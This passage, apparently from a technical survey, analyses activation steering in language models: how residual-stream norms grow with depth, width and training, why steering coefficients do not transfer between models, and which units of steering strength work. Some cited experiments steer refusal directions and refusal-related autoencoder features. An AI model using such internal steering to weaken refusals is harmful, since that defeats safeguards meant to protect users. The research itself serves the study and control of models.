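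Exponential growth also appears in newer models. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports it for every model tested. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports that between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the layers, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B. It also gives single-layer growth factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326, but these don't compound to the totals. At 1.326 per layer, Qwen3 8B would reach 4.4 in little more than five layers, and the middle half of its stack has 18. So the rate must vary a good deal from layer to layer.

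Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream falls sharply around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which is another reason to expect the norm to grow unevenly. A single growth rate probably won't hold across all the layers of such a model, so an engineer can't safely extrapolate the norm from a few early layers.

### Weight decay and extra normalization

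Most training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so one might expect it to stop residual norms from growing with depth. Every sublayer in a pre-norm model receives an input of roughly the same length, so it can write a longer update only if its weights are larger.

Developers often exempt the learned weights in the normalization step, usually called gains, from weight decay. The gains rescale each entry of the sublayer's input, so they can enlarge that input without being penalized. Franke and colleagues think the gains are the likely source of the long updates in later layers. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined the gains in 16 models from nine families and found that they grow with depth, most clearly in the normalization before the MLP. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the entries show the same nearly steady rise from layer to layer.

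Weight decay may still slow the growth. Figliolia and Millidge argue that it keeps later layers from writing updates large enough to match the residual stream, so those layers have less and less influence. They add that a sublayer can't scale its update to each token's norm, because normalization has removed that information. It can match the stream only on average, so its updates are too small for some tokens and too large for others.

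Some models also normalize each sublayer's output, which is called sandwich norm or Peri-Norm. If the gains in this second normalization stayed at 1, every update would have the same length and the norm would grow roughly as √n. But training can raise those gains too, and Figliolia and Millidge report that sandwich norm has much the same problems as normalizing only the output, where each update can lengthen the stream substantially. Gemma 2 uses sandwich norm. Its growth of 1.5 in the middle of the stack is modest, but its last layers behave very differently, as the case at the end of this section shows.

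Other designs change the norm on purpose. LayerNorm Scaling divides each sublayer's normalized input by the square root of its layer number, which limits the norm's growth. Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE has a residual stream with 4 to 100 times the variance of the standard version, so its norm is 2 to 10 times as large. In Figliolia and Millidge's comparison, standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger than those of a version that keeps the stream's direction and length separate. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore have very different norms.

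### Growth with width

The rule for width follows from the definition of length. If the residual stream has d entries whose root mean square is ρ, its norm is

‖h‖ = ρ√d

If the typical entry of the residual vector stays the same size as the model gets wider, the norm grows as the square root of the width. Doubling the width from 4,096 in Llama 3 8B to 8,192 in Llama 3 70B would multiply the norm by 1.41.

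The assumption that ρ stays constant has a theoretical basis. Maximal update parametrization is a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width. Under these rules, the typical activation entry stays the same size as the network gets wider, and every layer still learns at a useful rate. The assumption may not hold for a model trained another way, and the theory covers only changes in width, with the number of layers held constant.

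Real models get wider and deeper together. The table below combines the width factor with three assumptions about depth to predict how much larger the residual norm should be halfway through Llama 3 70B (layer 40 of 80) than halfway through Llama 3 8B (layer 16 of 32).

| Assumption about depth | Factor from depth | Factor from depth and width |
|---|---|---|
| same total growth over both stacks | 1.0 | 1.4 |
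| equal, independent updates at every layer | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4.5% growth per layer in both models | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The first row fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that a deeper model does similar computations in smaller steps. The last row assumes that each step stays the same size. For a steering vector of fixed length, the coefficient would have to grow by the same factor as the norm, so these assumptions alone leave the right coefficient uncertain by a factor of three.

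### What the measured norms show

The width rule fails even within a single model family. It predicts a steady rise in the norm from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 14B, by a factor of 1.6 overall, and the larger models' extra layers should add to that. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the norms varied substantially across the Qwen3 sizes but did not rise steadily, so its general remark that the norm grows with model size doesn't hold from one Qwen3 model to the next. Each size comes from its own training run, and differences between the runs evidently outweigh the predicted 1.6-fold increase.

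Residual norms differ much more between model families. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the mean norm halfway through the layers of four chat models of similar size. The last column of the table gives the coefficient a unit vector needs for a relative strength of 0.1.

| Model | Layer | Mean residual norm | Coefficient for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
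| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 16 of 32 | 10.4 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 of 28 | 267.1 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 of 42 | 403.3 | 40.3 |

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists a stream width of 3,584 entries for Gemma 9B and 4,096 for Llama 8B. The width rule therefore predicts a norm about 6% smaller in Gemma, but the measured norm is 43 times larger. Within the Gemma family, going from 9B to 27B widens the stream to 4,608 entries, for which the rule predicts an increase of only 13%. Moving a coefficient between families can therefore cause a far bigger error than the difference in width within a family could.

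Models with larger norms also needed wider coefficient sweeps. Bhandari and Wade found that Gemma needed a range about ten times wider than the other three models did, so they left it out of their sentiment experiments. Qwen, which has the second-largest norm, needed a wide range too. The range tracks the norm only roughly, since Gemma's norm is just one and a half times Qwen's. The norm therefore gives the coefficient's order of magnitude, but a small sweep is still needed to find the value.

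A few extreme entries may explain part of the gap between families. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work on "massive activations", single entries more than 3,000 times larger than the average. If a stream has 4,096 entries of size 1, its norm is 64. Raising one entry to 3,000 makes the norm about 3,000, whatever the width. Families that differ in these few entries could therefore have greatly different norms, even if most of their entries are similar in size.

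The training recipe also affects norms. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares norms at the first layer, before depth can have much effect. The StarCoder and Pythia families have high norms and OpenLLaMA has the lowest, while three generations of OLMo, which share much of their recipe, have similar norms. Within the StarCoder family, the norm jumps at the 7B model.

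Numerical precision may also affect the norm, which matters because many people run large models in 4-bit form to save memory. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, reports a norm of about 430 at layer 10 of a 4-bit Qwen model, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models, and attributes the difference to the 4-bit format. Some of the difference may come from the model family instead, because Bhandari and Wade averaged each model's norms over 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit runs, and Qwen's was still 28 times Llama's. Either way, it makes sense to measure the norm on the model that will be steered, at the precision it will run at.

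Residual norms are easy to measure because this takes only ordinary text and no steering. In the four main models of *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, norms varied most between texts in the first three layers, and even there the standard deviation was at most 16.5% of the mean. The first position in the text, which often holds a special marker, is best left out. In GPT-2 XL, the norm there is far larger than at other positions and follows a different curve, so including it would inflate the average.

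### Why the effect depends on relative strength

Since a sublayer reads the stream through a normalization step, passing the steered stream through that step shows what the sublayer receives. Leaving out the learned gains for the moment, RMSNorm turns a vector x of width d into √d · x/‖x‖. For the steered stream this gives

Norm(h + αv) = √d · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

Let ĥ and v̂ be the vectors h and v rescaled to length 1, take α as positive, and divide the top and bottom by ‖h‖. The result is

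Norm(h + αv) = √d · (ĥ + s·v̂) / ‖ĥ + s·v̂‖, where s = α‖v‖/‖h‖

The coefficient α, the vector's length and the residual norm now appear only in the ratio s, the relative strength. If the residual norm doubles, doubling α restores exactly the same input to the next sublayer.

When v is at right angles to h, the denominator is √(1 + s²). The next table shows the normalized stream's component along each direction, as a fraction of the stream's length.

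| Relative strength s | Original direction | Steering direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.894 |

At a low relative strength s, the steering direction grows almost in proportion to s, while the original content shrinks by only about s²/2, so gentle steering can work with little loss of that content. At a relative strength of 1, the original content has lost 29% of its size, and doubling the strength from there mostly shrinks it further.

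A fixed coefficient therefore steers different models by very different amounts. Going by the norms that Bhandari and Wade measured, a vector of length 1 with a coefficient of 5 has a relative strength of 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.012 in Gemma 2 9B. It turns the stream by 28 degrees in Llama and by less than 1 degree in Gemma. For this reason, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sweeps relative strengths from 0 to 1 in all three of its models instead of fixing α.

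*Rule vs. Consequence* supports the derivation with an experiment. A coefficient of 60 in the Qwen model gave a relative strength of 0.14. The researchers then matched that strength in a Llama model, which took a coefficient of only 2, and saw the same qualitative effects. The Qwen intervention was fairly mild by another measure too, since 94.2% of the stream's entries stayed within three standard deviations of their normal values. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and qualitatively similar effects could still differ in size.

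Two steering vectors of equal length can reach the sublayer at different strengths if the learned gains differ between the entries they fall on. Massive activations could make this worse. When a few huge entries account for most of the norm and the gains shrink those entries, a steering vector spread over the other entries reaches the sublayer with a relative strength greater than s. Using relative strength removes the largest source of error between models, but the same value of s may still have different effects in different models.

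A coefficient's relative strength also depends heavily on whether the researcher rescales the steering vector. A raw difference of means tends to be longer where the residual norm is larger, which offsets part of the change in norm. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model towards fear when it judges hazards. Its mean residual norm ranged from about 244 to 391 across layers 22 to 24, and the raw steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, about a seventh of the residual norm at both ends of the range. A coefficient of 1 on the raw vector would therefore have a similar relative strength at each of these layers. If the vector were rescaled to length 1, the same coefficient would be 1.6 times stronger, relative to the residual norm, where the norm is lowest than where it is highest.

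The offset is far from complete between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the raw vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the stream across Qwen3 models, with no clear trend by size. A coefficient of 1 could be more than twice as strong in one Qwen3 model as in another, and an engineer couldn't tell from the models' sizes which way to correct.

### What happens to the vector after it enters

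Relative strength is measured against the residual stream at the intervention layer. Later layers add their own updates, so the stream's norm keeps growing while the added vector's length stays the same. If the vector did not affect those updates, its relative strength at layer m would be α‖v‖/‖h_m‖. At 4.5% growth per layer, it would halve every 16 layers. In Qwen3 8B, a vector with a relative strength of 0.3 a quarter of the way up would fall to 0.07 by three quarters of the way up.

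This dilution isn't in itself a reason to steer late. If the engineer adds the same vector with the same coefficient at layer 8 instead of layer 13, it has the same length by layer 13, ignoring what the layers in between do with it. The only difference is that layers 9 to 13 also take it as input. Keeping the relative strength constant changes the result. The stream has a smaller norm at layer 8, so the same relative strength gives a shorter vector, which later growth then dilutes further. At equal relative strength, a vector added early is therefore a smaller share of the stream at the output than one added late.

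*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind for vectors that shift a model between short and long time horizons. The researchers raised the coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps at each layer and measured the effect with a classifier on the final layer. In every model, the later they added the vector, the steeper the response to the coefficient was. Dilution would produce this result if the added vector was a similar share of the stream at each layer, because the stream grows more between an early layer and the final layer than between a late layer and the final layer.

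Later layers don't simply ignore the vector, however. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the model's final output scores as

y(α) = Norm(h + αv + R(α)) W

where h is the stream at the intervention layer and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The term αv travels to the end unchanged, while R(α) collects everything that the later layers add, including their reaction to the steering. R(α) can't grow without limit, because those layers read a normalized input, which is why a huge coefficient drowns out the prompt. At usable coefficients R(α) may be as large as αv or larger. If it points along v, the later layers are amplifying the steering, and if it points the other way, they are cancelling it.

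Amplification is plausible when the vector resembles something the model already uses. In *Angular Steering*, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved further apart at each layer in every model. The refusal direction became more prominent through the early and middle layers, peaked at an intermediate depth, and then weakened slightly. So a refusal vector added before that peak may grow as later layers build on it, while an unrelated vector of the same length would only be diluted. But this evidence comes from ordinary prompts, and the later layers could be adding new information from the prompt rather than copying what is already in the stream.

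Matching the relative strength at the intervention layer may therefore not be enough when moving to a larger model. If the norm doubles between the intervention and the output in the small model but quadruples in the large one, the same initial relative strength ends up half as large at the large model's output as at the small one's. Keeping the same relative depth helps only if the norms grow similarly in both models, which the engineer can check by also measuring the norm at several later layers.

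### The last layers of Gemma 2 2B

A fixed range of coefficients can fail within a single model. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the residual norm rises with depth in Gemma 2 2B and says this is why identical coefficients act differently at different layers. Large coefficients applied at early layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while later layers generally did better. This is expected, since the same addition is larger relative to the residual stream at early layers, where the norm is smaller.

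Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered at later layers of the same model in *Look Before You Steer*. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of separate directions. For each feature related to refusal, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They tried the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

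| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 0.77 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 of 26 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 of 26 | 0.92 | no usable result |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 0.48 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 of 42 | 0.86 | 46% |

Khan and colleagues excluded layer 24 of the 2B model from their main analysis because so much of the text steered there broke down. The residual norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, a factor of 2.5 in two layers. It rose by a factor of 1.5 across the middle layers that Dhor and Chen analysed in the same model.

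Khan and colleagues blame the higher norm, which they believe made each coefficient apply about 2.5 times more force. This doesn't follow from their steering formula, which adds αv to the stream, so a higher norm makes the steering weaker relative to the stream. For a direction of length 1, the top coefficient of 20 has a relative strength of 0.27 at layer 22 and 0.11 at layer 24. If their code instead multiplied each coefficient by the norm, the added vector would be 2.5 times longer at layer 24, but so is the stream, and the relative strength would stay the same.

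The layer's position may explain this better. Only one or two layers come after layer 24, so the model can do little to correct a disturbance before choosing the next word. A feature direction added there also acts almost directly on the word scores, which could make the model repeat a few favoured tokens. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The other rows fit dilution much better. At later layers, more features fail to reach the target within the same range of coefficients. At layer 36 of the 9B model, the failed features still changed the model's behaviour at a coefficient of −20, so Khan and colleagues conclude that these features needed stronger steering than the range allowed.

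A failed sweep can therefore mean that the coefficients were too small or too large, and the score alone may not show which. In this study a keyword search counted refusals, and text that has collapsed into repetition contains no refusal phrases. At a coefficient of 20, the search agreed with an independent judge on only half the texts. A range that worked two layers earlier can be off by a factor of 2.5, so before extending a range that seems to do nothing, the engineer should read some outputs and compare the size of the added vector with the residual norm at that layer.

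## Does scaling the coefficient to the norm make it transferable?

If the effect of a steering vector depends on its length relative to the residual stream, an engineer could choose a relative strength once, on a small model, and scale the coefficient to each larger model's residual norm. This gets the order of magnitude right even between models whose norms differ forty-fold, but the coefficient still needs tuning. In the most direct test so far, four models from one family needed relative strengths that differed by a factor of two, with no steady trend by model size.

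"Scaling to the norm" can also mean several different things, and they don't always lead to the same coefficient.

### Five units for steering strength

In the table below, v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, h is the residual stream at one token, m is the layer's mean residual norm and d is the width. Δ is the difference of means before rescaling. In the last row, û is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v̂.

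| Unit | Steered stream | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| fraction c of the token's own norm | h + c‖h‖v̂ | relative strength at every token |
| fraction c of the layer's mean norm | h + c·m·v̂ | length of the addition at every token |
| k natural differences | h + k‖Δ‖v̂ | addition compared with the gap between the contrasted examples |
| k times the mean norm over the root of the width | h + k(m/√d)v̂ | addition compared with the stream's typical component along a random direction |
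| rotation to a cosine of γ | ‖h‖(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²)û) | final angle to the steering vector, and the norm |

Scaling to each token's own norm and scaling to the layer's mean norm give different results only when tokens have unequal norms. Suppose two tokens have norms of 50 and 100, the layer's mean norm is 75, and the coefficient c is 0.2. Scaling to each token's own norm adds vectors of length 10 and 20. Scaling to the mean adds a vector of length 15 to both, which is 0.3 times the first token's norm and 0.15 times the second's.

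The natural difference is the length of Δ, so adding a raw difference of means with a coefficient of 1 already uses this unit.

The fourth unit, from an informal forum proposal, is ‖h‖/√d, the typical size of the residual stream's component along a random direction. At k = 1, the relative strength is 1/√d, which is 0.0156 at a width of 4,096, 0.0110 at 8,192 and 0.0078 at 16,384. Copying k from Llama 3 8B to 405B would halve the relative strength. The unit equalizes relative strength between the layers of one model, but reducing relative strength with width has little justification. A steering vector isn't a random direction, and the next sublayer's input depends on relative strength whatever the width.

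Such small steps make more sense when the engineer steers many layers at once. If the vectors all point the same way and the norm stays constant across layers, steering half the layers adds a total of 16 × 0.0156 = 0.25 of the norm in Llama 3 8B and 40 × 0.0110 = 0.44 in the 70B model. The total would then grow with model size even though each step shrinks.

Rotation replaces part of the residual stream with the steering direction instead of adding to it, so the engineer doesn't need to know the norm.

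### Converting a coefficient between three models

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three chat models with directions from sparse autoencoders, all rescaled to length 1. They published the mean residual norm of each model at the steered layer. To keep the relative strength the same, multiply the coefficient by the ratio of the norms:

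new α = old α × (new mean norm / old mean norm)

Starting from a coefficient of 10 in the Llama model, this gives:

| Model | Mean norm | Relative strength of a coefficient of 10 | Matched coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 29% | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 1.3% | 221 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,577 | 0.6% | 451 |

The largest model has the smallest norm, so a rule that raised the coefficient with parameter count would fail here. The largest coefficients in the study's main sweeps were 10 for Llama, 400 for Gemma and 1,000 for Qwen, a hundredfold range. As relative strengths they are 0.29, 0.52 and 0.63, a range of about twofold. This is only weak evidence for using relative strength as the unit, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their ranges with the norms in mind.

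Better evidence comes from *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026), which steered towards emotions such as awe and horror without scaling to the norm. The steering needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Presa and de Oliveira attribute the gap mainly to the autoencoders, because Gemma's feature vectors all have length 1 and Llama's don't. But their steering formula divides each vector by its length, so the added vector's length equals the coefficient in both models, and the difference in feature vector length can't explain the gap.

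Differences in residual norms can explain why the two models' raw coefficient ranges are so far apart. At almost the same layers, Bhandari and Wade measured mean norms of 9.4 in this Llama model and 403 in this Gemma model. Dividing the coefficients by these norms gives relative strengths of 0.85 to 1.5 in Llama and 0.5 to 3.0 in Gemma, so the ranges now overlap. The norms come from a different study and probably from different texts, so the overlap matters more than the exact values.

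A working vector can look useless if its strength isn't rescaled for each model. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measures strength relative to the typical difference between groups of medical concepts, which has a length of 18.1 in Qwen3 8B and 666.6 in Gemma 3 4B. A raw strength that steered Qwen was only 0.02 of the typical difference in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector. At 0.55 of the typical difference, 118 answers changed. The researchers recommend reporting the number of changed answers alongside every effect, so that readers don't mistake a vector applied too weakly for one that doesn't work.

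### The same unit on four Qwen3 models

The most direct test of transfer is Vitenko's work on Qwen3. Vitenko maps one direction into three larger models, and adding it at a relative depth of about 0.7 shortens their reasoning. The strength is a fraction of the norm of each token's residual stream vector, so at a strength of 1 the added vector has the same norm as the vector it is added to. Vitenko steers only at paragraph breaks, from the 256th generated token onwards.

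Vitenko tuned the strength separately for each model on 400 development questions, mostly school maths. For the 1.7B model, Vitenko chose the strength that generated the fewest tokens while lowering accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. This reduced token use on those questions by 48.8%. For the larger models, Vitenko chose the strength whose reduction was closest to 48.8%, considering only strengths that lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point and at most doubled the share of answers that hit the token limit. Vitenko was therefore looking for the strength that has the same effect in each model, and if the unit were fully transferable, that strength would be the same number for every model.

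| Model | Tuned strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy change on competition problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings and the first accuracy column come from 400 separate test questions. The larger models answered at least 97.8% of these correctly without steering, which made damage hard to see. The losses on competition problems are more informative, and they don't shrink steadily as the models get larger.

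Copying the 1.7B model's strength of 1.00 would have oversteered the 8B and 30B models by a third and given the 235B model only two thirds of its tuned value. No simple correction for size fits, because the tuned value falls to 0.75 and then doubles to 1.50 as the models get larger. The root-of-width unit predicts a drop from 1.00 to 0.71 between the 1.7B and 8B models, close to the 0.75 that Vitenko found. But for it to predict 1.50 at 235B, the largest model would have to be less than half as wide as the smallest.

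Some of the differences may be noise. In a separate run on the 1.7B model, halving the strength from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the saving only from 32.2% to 29.8%, so a gap between 0.75 and 1.00 may mean little. It also halved the accuracy loss. The small model's value could also be higher than 1.00, which was the highest strength in its sweep. The 235B model's value is less likely to be noise, because it was not far below a strength of 2, at which the model hit the token limit in 39% of its answers.

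Vitenko didn't tune raw coefficients for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much normalization helped within Qwen3. But a factor of two is small next to the 45-fold difference in norm between the Llama and Qwen models in the worked example. An engineer who started from the 1.7B value and tried strengths from half to double that value would have covered all four models.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tested one relative strength on five Qwen3 models without retuning. It counts a concept as steerable if the concept's vector raises the probability of its words relative to those of a matched concept, the matched concept's vector does the reverse, and random vectors do neither. The first row below uses a relative strength of 1 at two thirds of the model's depth. For the second row, the researchers chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on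 others.

| Setting | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| tuned | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

With the fixed setting, steering seems to collapse in some of the larger models, but the vectors still work there after tuning. The change in strength doesn't explain the whole difference, because tuning also moved the layer to about 0.8 of the depth and the second row uses a larger set of concepts. But the effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then declined, so a strength of 1 was probably too high for several of the models.

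The same study shows how raw coefficients can distort a comparison between model sizes. With a raw coefficient, a fixed layer and a simple score, the effect of steering appeared to grow steadily from 0.6B to 14B. Normalizing the coefficient, using a better score or tuning the layer was enough on its own to remove the trend, so normalization is one of several ways to avoid misreading a large model.

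### Which tokens go into the mean

A layer's "mean norm" depends on which tokens you average. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much norms vary three quarters of the way through seven models. Each figure in the table is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, averaged over ten collections of text.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
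|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |

The middle column is so high because the first few positions of a prompt have much larger norms than the rest. In Llama and Qwen, as in GPT-2 XL, the first token's activation can have a far larger norm than any other. The first token is an attention sink, meaning that later tokens attend to it heavily whatever it contains, and massive activations typically occur at such positions.

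One token of this kind can dominate the mean. In a prompt of 40 tokens, if 39 have a norm of 10 and the first has a norm of 1,000, the mean is about 35. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report the same mean for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, while Bhandari and Wade report 9.4 for the same model at layer 16. Ordinary growth in the norm over three layers is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen averaged over every prompt token, including the chat template at the start, so a few tokens with very large norms may account for most of the difference. If the typical token's norm is nearer 10, a coefficient of 10 in the worked example has a relative strength of about 1 instead of 0.29.

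Their Qwen measurements suggest the same problem. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to a stream with the published mean norm of 1,577 should make the stream 1.18 times as long, but they measured 1.57. They also report a cosine of 0.64 between the stream before and after steering, which corresponds to a relative strength of 1.2. The typical stream must therefore have had a norm of about 830, roughly half the published mean.

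Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to the lower norm of completion tokens, about 840. But they averaged the length ratio over prompt tokens, so prompt tokens with very large norms are at least as likely a cause. Such tokens raise the mean norm a lot, but each counts only once in an average of ratios. Either way, if the Llama strength of 0.29 were right, the matched coefficient for Qwen would be 451 with the published prompt mean and about 240 with the completion mean.

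An engineer can avoid most of this by averaging only over the tokens the vector will be added to, usually generated ones. Using the median is safer still. In the six chat models, the norms of generated tokens vary by only 11–21%, so scaling the coefficient to each token's own norm differs little from scaling it to the layer's mean. With a spread of 12.5% and an average relative strength of 0.3, a vector of constant length has a relative strength of 0.27 at a token whose norm is one standard deviation above the mean and 0.34 at one whose norm is one standard deviation below. With the 52.7% spread at Gemma's last prompt token, the same calculation gives 0.20 and 0.63. Scaling to each token's own norm therefore matters for Gemma, and it also matters for the Llama model without chat training.

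Own-norm scaling is risky if the engineer also steers the prompt. The first token has a huge norm, so the method adds a proportionally large vector there, whereas a vector of constant length would barely change the residual stream's direction. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so changing its direction could do damage throughout the text. Vitenko's method avoids this risk by steering only generated tokens.

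### Why equal relative strengths act differently

The residual norm measures the magnitude of the residual stream where the vector is added. The strength of the vector's effect on later layers depends on its direction, even within one model.

Vitenko also built a standard difference-of-means vector for the 1.7B model, subtracting activations before paragraphs that begin with "Wait" from those before ordinary paragraphs. Under the same selection rule, this vector's best strength was 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the original direction. The best strengths of these two vectors, which had the same purpose and were applied at the same layer of the same model, differed as much as the tuned strengths did across the four model sizes.

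Reversing a vector keeps its length but can change how strongly it can be applied before the output degrades. At a strength of 1, Vitenko's direction shortened the answers. The opposite direction at the same strength made them more than three times as long, and 55% of them hit the token limit, compared with under 1% without steering. An engineer therefore can't assume that a relative strength tuned to increase a behaviour will also work for reducing it.

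Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched the geometry even more closely. On Qwen3 1.7B, they compared the sum of three feature directions with random directions, choosing coefficients so that both changed the stream's norm by about the same amount and had about the same cosine to the original stream. With the three features, 7 of 72 completions broke down into placeholder text. With random directions, 6 of 2,400 did. The random directions also did damage, but in a different way, by reducing the variety of words.

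Khan and colleagues found that, among sparse-autoencoder features at a single layer, the coefficient needed was related to how densely other features surround the one being steered. Scaling to the norm can't remove this variation, because the residual norm is the same for every feature at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses each token's own norm and still chooses the best strength separately for each concept.

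Two models can also differ in how strongly they respond to a direction, which may be why Qwen3 235B needed twice the steering strength that the 8B model did. Or the mapped vector may have been a less accurate copy in the largest model. Vitenko compared the copy with a vector built on the larger model only at 8B and 30B, where the two were almost identical.

### Is the natural difference a better yardstick?

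*FearCaut-Qwen* argues against measuring strength by the residual norm. In its vision-language model, the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes was about a seventh of the residual stream's norm. A relative strength of 1 would therefore push the model about seven times further than that difference, well outside anything that occurred in training. Adding the difference at its original length moves a neutral scene's activations to about the level of the average frightening scene.

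This isn't a decisive objection to the unit itself, because nobody has to use a relative strength of 1, and a strength of 0.14 adds the same vector as one natural difference. A better argument for the natural difference is that if a model separates two behaviours by a small distance, its later layers must be able to respond to small distances along that direction. The natural difference might then capture some of the sensitivity that the residual norm misses. It also leaves out massive activations that are the same in both sets of examples, because they cancel in the subtraction.

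*FearCaut-Qwen* doesn't support this very well. It tested strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 natural differences in each direction, and accepted a strength only if the model could still recognize other emotions. For fear, 0.5 passed in both directions, but at 1, balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers for each emotion, averaged across emotions) fell from 0.611 to 0.339. Happiness passed only at +0.5. No strength passed for sadness, and even +0.5 made the model label almost every image as sad.

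Measuring strength in natural differences therefore didn't give three emotions the same usable strength within one model. The smallest strength tried may have been too large for sadness. The usable strength for fear was half a natural difference, which is a relative strength of only about 0.07. However, the study defines vectors for three neighbouring layers, and their effects may add up.

The natural difference, Δ, also depends on the examples used to compute it. Panickssery and colleagues' paired prompts differ in only one letter, but looser examples also differ in topic, style or length, and Δ includes those differences too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* took about 90% of a concept's examples from one cluster of topics. A vector built from their average had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so its length mostly reflected the topic. An engineer who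 wants to carry a multiple of Δ to a larger model should at least compute Δ from the same examples on both models.

The two units can give coefficients that differ by more than a factor of two, because the natural difference is a much larger share of the residual norm in some Qwen3 models than in others. None of these studies tuned the coefficient in both units on the same set of models, so they don't show which unit transfers better. Until someone does this, it makes sense to calculate the coefficient both ways and test the range between the two results.

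### Separating the angle from the norm

Adding a vector changes the stream's direction and usually its length. Aparin and Gaintseva separated these two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic text. They steered every token at three quarters of the depth.

To check where the models store the concepts, they first trained simple linear classifiers to recognize each concept from the full residual stream, from the stream rescaled to length 1, and from its norm alone. For sentiment in short film reviews, the classifiers for Llama 3.1 70B were right 92.0% of the time with the full stream, 92.5% with the rescaled stream and 45.2% with the norm alone. The pattern was the same for the other models and datasets, and the classifiers that used only the norm were close to guessing. So the information about these concepts is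 in the direction of the stream, and the angle is a reasonable measure of how strongly a concept is present.

Equal relative strengths don't give equal angles, because tokens start from different places. If a token's stream has a cosine of q with the steering vector before the intervention, the coefficient that brings it to a cosine of γ is

α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − q²)/√(1 − γ²) − q)

A token whose activation starts at right angles to the steering vector (q = 0) needs a relative strength of 0.58 to reach a cosine of 0.5. One that starts at q = 0.2 needs 0.37, and one that starts at q = −0.2 needs 0.77. Two models whose activations lean towards or away from a behaviour by different amounts before steering would therefore need different relative strengths to reach the same angle.

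To isolate the effect of the norm, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every token to the same cosine and then multiplied the stream's norm by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In the table, perplexity is a multiple of its unsteered value, and gain is the average improvement in the steered behaviour.

| Target cosine | Gain, norm kept (points) | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | 70B model, norm kept | 70B model, norm × 1.2 |
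|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
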